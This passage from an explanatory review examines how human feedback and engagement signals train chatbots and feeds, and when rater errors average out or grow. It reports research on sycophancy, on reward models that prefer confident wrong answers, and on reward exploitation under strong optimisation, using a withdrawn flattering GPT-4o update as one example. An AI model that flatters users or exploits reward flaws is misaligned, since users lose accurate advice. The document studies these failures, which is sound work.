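# Human feedback and engagement metrics in AI training, and whether they amplify human errors

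## What signals do AI systems learn from, and why are they stand-ins?

Chatbots and recommendation feeds learn much of their behaviour from people's reactions. For chatbots, these reactions are mostly judgements, such as a paid rater picking the better of two answers or a user clicking a thumbs-up. Feeds learn mostly from reactions in the form of behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time and whether people come back the next day. Developers rely on these reactions because they can collect them in bulk, whereas during training they usually can't measure what they want, such as whether an answer is true or a user ends up better off. But people's reactions contain mistakes, and researchers disagree about how training affects those mistakes.

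*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the science, uses a medical question as an example of one whose answer is hard to check. A 75-year-old woman has high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease, a history of falls and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Should she take warfarin, a blood thinner? The drug makes a stroke less likely, but given her kidney disease and falls, it could cause internal bleeding. Suppose her son asks a chatbot, which shows him two replies and asks which he prefers. One says that warfarin is a standard treatment and that he has nothing to worry about. The other explains both risks and suggests that he raise the bleeding risk with her doctor first. He is frightened, so he picks the first reply because it is kinder. The developer records that he preferred that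 reply, but not that he was frightened. In the next round of training, the developer uses his choice as evidence of what a good answer looks like.

The developer would have liked to know whether the woman fares better. Finding out would take months of follow-up, access to her medical records and some way of estimating what would have happened on different advice. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an experienced doctor would need time and close attention to grade the reply, and training needs grades for far more replies than doctors could read. Some questions have no agreed answer; another of their examples is a family that disagrees about euthanasia for a comatose uncle. They also note that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a proof checker or a unit test can supply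 a verifiable reward.

So developers use a *surrogate*, a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome they want, to train a system or choose between versions of it. An *approval signal* is a surrogate based on people's judgements of an output, such as the son's choice. An *engagement signal* is a surrogate based on people's behaviour, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. Unlike an approval signal, a return visit doesn't record an opinion about the answer. If the son returns the next evening, it may be because the answer helped or because he is still anxious.

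### From a choice between two answers to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on approval signals is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline. Developers first train a language model on a large body of text, then on examples of good answers, so that it can follow instructions. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater chooses between them. Choosing takes less work than writing an ideal answer, and for qualities such as tact or harmlessness there is no single correct answer to write.

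But a choice carries very little information. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbot answers. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was the accurate one. It was also longer, more courteous and more cautious, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led to the choice.

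The developer then fits a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which output people would prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a rater will choose one answer over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. Because only differences matter, adding ten points to every answer would change no prediction, and the scale has no fixed mark for "true" or "safe". A high score means that people would probably choose this answer over the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

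Developers often build the reward model from a language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. The new layer works from the model's internal description of the prompt and the answer, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a small open model. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and developers fit the weights by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' numbers. Any feature that tends to accompany the chosen answer gains weight, whether raters are rewarding accuracy or a soothing tone, so the score can pick up their errors as well as their knowledge.

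In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training maximises

average score − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The number τ sets the price of drifting. Liu and colleagues explain why developers need the penalty: without it, training can push the model towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the reward model and are no better for people. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and gives that as the reason why optimisation needs restraint. A small τ means strong *optimisation pressure*, that is, a hard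 push towards whatever scores well.

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. This simplifies the engineering, but the data still records the same choices.

### From a click to a ranked feed

A video or news feed works in a similar way but learns from different data. Software first narrows a large catalogue to a shortlist for each user. A model trained on logs of past behaviour then estimates how likely the user is to click on each item and how long they would stay. A formula combines these estimates into one score, and the feed shows the items in order of score. The company logs what the user does next and retrains the model on it.

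Say the same son opens a video app. A cardiologist's clip on bleeding risk has a predicted click rate of 10% and would hold him for two minutes if he clicked, so its expected watch time is 0.2 minutes. A clip with the title "The heart drug doctors won't take themselves" has a click rate of 25% and would hold him for three minutes, which makes 0.75. The second clip goes on top. Neither figure depends on whether the clip is right, except so far as accuracy happens to affect clicking and watching. (These numbers are invented, and real products add other signals and rules, but the core calculation looks like this.)

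The feed differs from RLHF in ways that matter later. Nobody asks the user for a judgement. The feed selects items that other people made, so the pressure falls on the selection and, after a while, on the people who make the items. The log contains reactions only to what the feed displayed, so the company learns nothing about a clip ranked too low to be shown. This basic recipe also has no counterpart to τ, so it does not penalize drift from a starting point.

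Chatbots can learn from engagement too. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers have optimised some AI products for it, including some companion apps. They point out that what users of such products want in the moment, such as more engagement, can differ from what they say they want after time to reflect.

### Which signals current models learn from

Developers publish only part of their training recipes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fairly plain account of the signals the company uses. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had made the chatbot flatter its users. The company says that during reinforcement learning it rates each response on several reward signals, which cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like the response. The choice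 of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The withdrawn update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

Developers also use stand-ins after training. Before a launch, OpenAI gave candidate models to a small number of users and compared them on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns", a term it did not define. If usage patterns include how much people use the product, engagement can influence which model is released even if it was never a training reward.

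That account dates from May 2025 and covers one company. Across the field, the September 2026 revision of Lambert's textbook divides the training that follows initial training on text into three methods: imitation of example answers, preference tuning (where RLHF dominates), and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which is the newest. RLHF drew most of the attention in early 2023 and is now one component among several. Lambert describes preference tuning as mostly about style and subtle, hard-to-quantify preferences, while verifiable rewards improve performance where a program can check the result. If that division is right, approval signals matter most for answers that no program can check, like the kind the son was asking for. Some developers also use AI judges for part of the feedback. People outside the companies mostly don't know how much each signal counts in the most advanced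 models, and Bengio and colleagues list the lack of public information about development among the main gaps in the evidence.

### Errors that cancel and errors that survive

Suppose the reassuring answer about warfarin is wrong for this patient, but some raters choose it anyway. The effect on training depends first on whether their error is random or systematic. A *random error*, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, can favor either answer. If each of 101 raters independently has a 30% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong less than one time in ten thousand. A *systematic error* favors the same kind of answer across raters. If most people find reassurance more convincing than they should, asking another thousand will only give stronger evidence of that preference. RLHF can average out random errors without putting every question to a hundred people,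 because the reward model fits one scoring rule to all the comparisons at once, and errors on one prompt can cancel errors on another.

Raters can disagree without any of them making an error. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as subjective and heterogeneous as well as noisy, and two people can reasonably want different things from the same answer. The distinction between random and systematic error applies cleanly only to questions that have a correct answer.

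After training, the mistake may be *copied* (about as common in the system's outputs as in the human judgements), *averaged out* (rarer, because the errors cancelled) or *amplified* (more frequent or larger than in some stated baseline). Whether it counts as amplified depends on the baseline, as a small calculation shows. Suppose 70% of raters choose the false reassurance over the accurate reply, and the starting model writes the two equally often. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the false reassurance a reward r about 0.85 points higher. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ). The results depend on τ as follows.

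| Price of drifting (τ) | Trained model gives the false reassurance | Compared with the raters (70%) | Compared with the starting model (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% of the time | less often | more often |
| 1 | 70% | equally often | more often |
| 0.25 | 97% | more often | more often |

In the first row, the model gives the false reassurance less often than the raters chose it but more often than the starting model did, so two researchers could report opposite findings from the same result. The improvement on the raters comes from the drift penalty, not from their errors averaging out. The bottom row shows amplification by either standard. Strong pressure can also help, because if only 30% of raters had chosen the false reassurance, the setting that produced 97% would produce 3%. These percentages are not forecasts, since real training has far more than two possible answers, an imperfect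 reward model and an algorithm that only approximates the exact solution.

A third baseline, which the table omits, is the user population over time: what people believe or do before a system has been in use for a while, compared with what they believe or do afterwards. A chatbot that copied its raters' errors exactly could still make those errors more common in public by repeating them to people who did not already hold them. Studies of feeds often need this baseline because a feed has no obvious "model before training" for comparison.

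### The claim that small errors grow

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which 96 experts helped to write, notes that human attention, comprehension and trustworthiness are imperfect and that this limits the systems people train. It adds that "even slight imperfections in feedback from humans can be amplified" when developers use that feedback to train highly capable systems, with potentially serious consequences.

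Bengio cites no experiment for that sentence, only the edition's own discussion of how people might lose control of AI. The same chapter describes a relevant study, in which training for human approval on especially hard questions made mistakes harder for people to spot and did not make the answers more accurate. That finding concerns how well errors are hidden, not whether small errors become large ones. Bengio's sentence also doesn't specify the baseline or whether the imperfections are random or systematic. Read literally, "can be amplified" is true if it happens even once, and the table above already gives one theoretical case. It is much harder to establish how often amplification happens in real systems, and under what conditions.

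In the corresponding passage of the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues instead call positive human feedback "a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour", subject to human error and bias, and make no claim about amplification. Elsewhere they warn that over-optimising for approval can produce deceptive or sycophantic behaviour. Sycophancy means affirming what a user believes or wants to hear at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. They come closest to the older claim in the chapter on loss of control, where they report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to arrive at unwanted behaviours that the feedback rewards by mistake. This evidence links the danger to the system's capability, but does not establish how large the human error has to be for the danger to arise.

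## What mistakes do people make when they judge AI answers, and do reward models learn them?

Researchers audit the feedback to find out which errors get into training. Some ask the same person the same question twice. Others look for features that the winning answers share, or give a reward model two answers, one of which they know is wrong. These audits have found a lot of random error and several systematic errors. The systematic errors vary more between datasets than the usual focus on flattery suggests.

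### How often raters agree

Two people who compare the same pair of answers often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), a paper on producing comparison data automatically, raters could choose either answer or call a tie, and they agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples.

People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of those where they had first called one answer only slightly better. The researchers left these weak preferences out when they tested models.

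If each participant has a settled preference but picks against it with probability e, two choices match when both follow the preference or both go against it, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². A match rate of 0.68 gives e = 0.2, so one choice in five would be a random error of the kind that pooling mostly removes.

But perhaps the participants had no settled preference to begin with. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot because the task requires one. In PRISM, the feedback dataset with the question about South Africa's president, one rater scored the same exchange three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 points out of 100. The exchange was just a user typing "Hello" and the chatbot offering to help. In PluriHarms, a dataset where people rate how harmful prompts are, the same person's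 scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters also gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors would not average out. They may be right, but part of the pattern could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. It's also unclear whether the consistent raters are more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the inconsistent ones would produce a better reward model.

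### The pull of agreement

The best-known audit of a systematic error is about sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected from crowd-workers. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula much like the Bradley–Terry one:

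P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here σ is the logistic function. Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's fitted weight. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. All else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

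Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that endorsed the false belief and one that corrected it and explained why. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model used to train Claude 2, a chatbot from 2023, had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

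A newer audit, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), gives a milder picture. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not an error. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to grade how far each answer agreed with it, from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which people preferred the less agreeable answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. A positive gap means people leaned towards agreement.

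| Dataset | Who judged | Gap over all claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd-workers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, the gap in favour of the more agreeable answer was far smaller for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones, so much of the raters' preference for agreement may have been justified. But public voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin even when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

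Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, conclude that the findings weaken the simple explanation that raters generally like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They suggest that the way developers ask for a judgement matters, since someone voting for a favourite chatbot may judge differently from someone whose task draws attention to values. Still, even justified agreement could cause problems. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can fit the raters' choices well by rewarding agreement in general, and it will then score answers inaccurately when a user is wrong.

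### Errors that a whole workforce could share

A rater's judgement may also depend on working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress can change what people reward. For example, a contractor's employee who has spent weeks reading accounts of abuse, on low pay and with little support, might come to favour answers that keep offering comfort over answers that move on to practical help. If her colleagues work under the same conditions, their judgements may shift in the same direction.

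Suppose 20% of judgements come from raters in such a state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The pooled preference for that answer then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points. If it would otherwise have been 50%, it becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 points higher. As with any systematic error, pooling judgements doesn't remove this shift, even if each rater's state is independent of the others', as long as the effect is in the same direction on average.

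Raters whose judgements are correlated also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If N raters work in groups of n, and ρ is the correlation within a group, the effective number of independent raters is N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For example, a thousand raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Checking whether raters agree can't reveal an error they share. Suppose 70% of raters choose the false reassurance in the warfarin question. Two raters picked at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If worse conditions raise the share to 90%, two raters will agree 82% of the time, so the data will look more reliable as the error becomes more common. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons won't reveal the error either if the same workforce supplied them.

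The arithmetic applies to any bias that raters share, but a bias caused by stress has only been proposed so far. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure it, and they chose their percentages for illustration. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters either. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, which are related but different jobs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that raters should increasingly favour unconditional validation as they see more disturbing material. Testing it would require individual rating histories, which companies keep private.

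### Which errors turn up in reward models

Reward models are easier to audit than people, because a researcher can run thousands of pairs of answers through a model and read off the scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models. Four were recent and near the top of a standard leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The researchers mostly used questions with known answers, so they could tell when a reward model scored a wrong answer above a right one.

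To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems with correct ones of similar length, around 180 words. They then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the results. The older model picked the short correct solution 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, but picked the padded one 83.7% of the time, so it was evidently judging by length. Padding made the recent models less accurate. One from the Allen Institute for AI fell from 81.2% correct to 56.2%. Developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this correction can go too far.

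Confident wording also had a strong effect on the scores. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer, the reward models became 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong answer stated without hedging. They also tended to score an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, so a chatbot trained on those scores would be rewarded more for a mistake if it sounded sure. The order of the options mattered too, with most of the models doing better when the correct option came first and the older model strongly favouring the last option.

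To test for faulty agreement, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added "I think the answer is…", followed by a wrong option, to the user's message and checked whether the model now scored that option higher than the correct one. The best model made this error about 24% of the time and the older one 63%, while the other three had rates of 31%, 43% and 58%.

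Some of these switches may have come from general instability, since any change to a prompt can reorder scores that were close. The researchers also tested suggestions of the correct option. The older model accepted 60% of correct suggestions and 63% of wrong ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The model that best resisted wrong suggestions accepted 96% of correct ones.

### Why the fix had a cost

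Fein and colleagues tried to remove these errors without retraining. They averaged the reward model's internal descriptions, the lists of numbers behind its scores, over answers that agreed with a user's suggestion, did the same for answers that disagreed, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p that roughly represents agreement. For each new answer with internal description h, they removed the part that lies along p before computing the score:

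h′ = h − (p · h)p

When the method used a direction for hedging instead of agreement, it cut the average penalty for sounding unsure to almost nothing. It also reduced most of the length errors, with little loss of accuracy on a general test. It did much worse on agreement with the user. On BigBench, a broad set of reasoning tasks, one model's faulty agreement fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its useful agreement also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Agreement is useful when the reward model gets a question wrong by itself and the user suggests the right answer. Useful agreement fell in every combination of model and benchmark where faulty agreement fell. For the Allen Institute's model on mathematics, useful agreement dropped from 96.3% to 27.6% while faulty agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

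Fein and colleagues explain this by saying that agreement overlaps with useful signals inside the reward model. A user's suggestion is often good evidence about the answer, so it makes sense for a reward model to give it some weight. Subtracting one direction reduces that weight whether the user is right or wrong. A better fix would have to depend on whether the suggestion is correct, which the reward model was already supposed to judge.

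These results don't prove that the reward models learned their errors from human raters. Fein and colleagues tested finished models and did not trace each error back to the comparisons used in training. Three of the five were Skywork models, trained on data that people and AI systems had curated together. The reversed length error also seems more likely to come from the developers' corrections than from a preference for short answers. Earlier work by Sharma and colleagues provides stronger evidence of a human source, because they found a bias towards agreement both in the human comparisons and in a reward model trained partly on them.

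### When length and warmth are real merits

A longer answer may win because it is better. When Sharma and colleagues tested the Claude 2 reward model, a bare statement that the user was wrong scored lower than a sycophantic answer 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, and the explanation needed extra words. Warmth can also make an answer better. If the son asking about warfarin is frightened, a kind reply may help him take in the warning about bleeding, so a rater who rewards that kindness has not made a mistake.

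An audit therefore has to change only an answer's style and keep its substance fixed, as Fein and colleagues did by padding a solution without altering its result. This is feasible in mathematics, but style and substance are harder to separate in open-ended advice, where Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure.

The same difficulty affects public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, visitors compare two answers, usually from different models, and vote for one. A ranking built from such votes can adjust for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

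P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + βd)

Here s_A and s_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, d is the difference in length or formatting between their answers, and β is how much that difference sways voters. If long answers win whichever chatbot writes them, β accounts for that advantage, and the strengths compare the chatbots as though their answers were equally long. But the formula can't separate padding from explanation, so it lowers the estimated strength of a chatbot that wins by explaining more as well as one that wins by rambling. It also doesn't correct for voters' preference for answers that agree with them, except where those answers are also longer or more heavily formatted.

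Random error can also distort a leaderboard if developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a chatbot, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will overstate the chatbot's true strength by about 15 points on average. Voters' random errors would mostly cancel out in an average of all ten scores, but the company publishes the score that those errors raised the most.

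### From the signal to the trained model

An audit can show that a signal rewards agreement, but not how a model will behave after training on it. Sharma and colleagues got different results from the same reward model depending on how they used it. Answers that repeated a user's mistake without correcting it became less common when the researchers generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest, but these answers became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

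Sycophancy may also come from earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it at successive stages in three open models, using three tests. After training on example answers, but before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine before-and-after comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These results don't isolate the effect of human judgement, though. For Tülu 3, one of the three models, the developers had GPT-4o rate the newly generated comparisons, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, which means that much of its preference data came from another chatbot.

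## When does training average a human error out, and when does it enlarge it?

In the warfarin example, a chatbot trained on the raters' choices could make their mistake less often than they did, equally often, or nearly every time. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out in general terms what determines which of these happens. They study one mistake, agreement with a user who is wrong, but their main formula holds for any measurable feature of an answer.

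### Training as reweighting

Shapira and colleagues start from the exact solution behind the warfarin example, in which the trained model gives an answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing the answer, r(y) is the answer's score, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimisation pressure β is 1/τ, where τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In this idealised picture, training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but it adds no answers that the starting model couldn't already write.

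Suppose that, before training, a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections share another. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula puts its score ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points, above the correction's. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 for each unit of β. At β = 1, the odds rise from 30:70 to 45:70, so the chatbot agrees 39% of the time.

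Now suppose the raters favour the correct answer but choose the wrong one by accident 40% of the time. The gap between the scores is the same size but has the opposite sign, so each unit of β divides the odds that an answer agrees with the false belief by 1.5. The table gives the share of answers that agree with it.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60–40 | Raters prefer the correct answer 60–40 |
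|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

The raters make many mistakes in both columns. But when most of them choose the correct answer, people who are wrong 40% of the time can train a chatbot that is wrong 1% of the time. Training moves the chatbot towards whichever answer most raters chose, and stronger pressure moves it further. Strong pressure therefore works rather like a majority vote, in which even a narrow majority decides the result.

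Whether training amplifies the error still depends on the baseline. When raters lean towards agreement, any pressure makes the chatbot more sycophantic than it was before training. But it becomes more sycophantic than the raters, who choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, only when β exceeds about 3.1.

### When answers of the same kind score differently

Real corrections don't all get the same score, and neither do real agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a more general result. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the frequency of agreement by

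Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

where the covariance runs over the answers that the starting model would write. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights exp(β × r). For a yes-or-no feature like this one, the change can also be written as

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is their average weight and m₀ is the average weight of the corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the starting model almost always corrects the user, because there are then few agreeing answers to promote. With the 60–40 lean towards agreement, a chatbot that starts at 0.1% instead of 30% reaches only about 5% at β = 10. What a model learned before RLHF therefore affects how much damage a biased reward can do.

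Under weak pressure, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, so sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and falls if they score lower. This simpler condition, the *mean-gap condition*, can fail under strong pressure, because the weights grow exponentially with the score and a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others.

For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% are so good that they score 2. The agreeing answers have the higher average, and at β = 2 their share rises from 30% to 67%. But at β = 10 it drops to 0.2%, because the few excellent corrections have displaced almost everything else. If the rare high scorers were flattering answers instead, the same effect would reduce accuracy.

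A similar formula covers best-of-N selection, where a developer generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The change in agreement is N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. A larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring answers, so N acts as the pressure. This formula is exact when no scores tie, whereas the exponential formula describes an ideal that reinforcement learning only approaches.

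### From the scores back to the raters

Where does a gap in the average scores come from? Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create one directly, since a comparison between two agreeing answers says nothing about how agreement fares against correction. Shapira and colleagues call these comparisons mixed pairs and summarise them in a single number:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

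Here P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters' choices perfectly, B equals the gap between the average scores. A positive B then means weak pressure will increase sycophancy. In the worked example, B is 0.41 when raters lean towards agreement and −0.41 when they lean towards the correct answer.

B averages log-odds rather than percentages, so it can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose raters prefer 90% of agreeing answers to corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so absurd that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but B is about −0.09 because log-odds give more weight to the lopsided preferences. Very weak training pressure would therefore reduce sycophancy slightly. At β = 1, however, the share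 of agreeing answers would rise from 30% to 37%, because training quickly discards the absurd ones and promotes the rest. B is a good guide to the direction of weak training, but a developer who applies stronger pressure also needs to know how widely the scores vary.

The Bradley–Terry formula never fits people's choices perfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect fits. A lean of 0.41 guarantees a positive gap if the actual and predicted probabilities for mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average. With larger misfits there is no guarantee, and they construct an example in which B is positive but the fitted scores favour correction.

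A positive B is a preference for agreement with the user, whichever side of a debate the user takes. The same raters could reward agreement with users who think a tax is too high and with users who think it is too low. A reward model trained on equal numbers of both opinions would still learn to favour agreement.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might lean this way. A rater may find the agreeing answer more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's misconception and think the answer is right. If shared misconceptions matter much, the lean should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as chatbot users do when they click a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such data produces more sycophantic models than data from independent raters, but did not test this. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues doesn't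 settle the question either. The crowd-workers behind HH-RLHF and the visitors to Chatbot Arena both judged answers to their own messages, yet leaned by different amounts. A crowd-worker playing a user also may not believe what she types.

### What random error costs

Random error still narrows the gap between the scores, so reaching a given error rate takes a higher β. If raters who favour the correct answer pick the wrong one by mistake 10% of the time, the chatbot's error rate falls from 30% to about 4.5% at β = 1. If they do so 40% of the time, reaching 4.5% takes a β of about 5.4.

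Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a similar pattern by a different route. They studied training on automatic checks that sometimes give the wrong verdict, such as incomplete unit tests for code. Their key quantity is

J = (share of correct answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a positive J eventually drives the share of wrong answers to zero and a negative J drives it to one, provided the language model sometimes writes both right and wrong answers. The amount of noise affects only how fast this happens. With J = 0.5, for instance, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect check. Rad and colleagues then trained a small open language model on Python tasks and deliberately corrupted the verdicts. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, consistent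 with the mathematical model.

This supports the claim that the direction of the lean matters more than the amount of noise, but the noise in the experiment was artificial. The mathematical model also assumes that all wrong answers to a question are equally likely to pass. A check that catches most wrong answers but reliably passes one kind would have a positive J, and training could still make that kind more common.

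Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited judgements and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution, so their analysis doesn't show how many judgements it takes for random errors to cancel. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied finite data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, so they knew the "true" score of every answer, and trained much smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. When they added random error that reversed 33.6% of the labels, the selected answers still improved with more comparisons. The improvement followed roughly the same curve as without the noise, though less closely.

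The curve flattens early. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K limits how far the trained model may drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, more pressure brings no further gain and risks favouring answers that the reward model overrates. Each doubling of the data supports only about 0.7 more units of drift. So even purely random errors cancel only while the pressure stays modest relative to the data.

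More data doesn't help in the same way with a systematic error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence from other kinds of machine learning that larger datasets don't reliably prevent bias amplification. The experiment by Aouad and colleagues can't show what happens when people share a mistake, because its simulated raters had no systematic error relative to the true score.

### How often real reward models lean the wrong way

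Shapira and colleagues measured how common the lean toward agreeing with the user is. They took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply with "Are you sure?" In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put factual accuracy first. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

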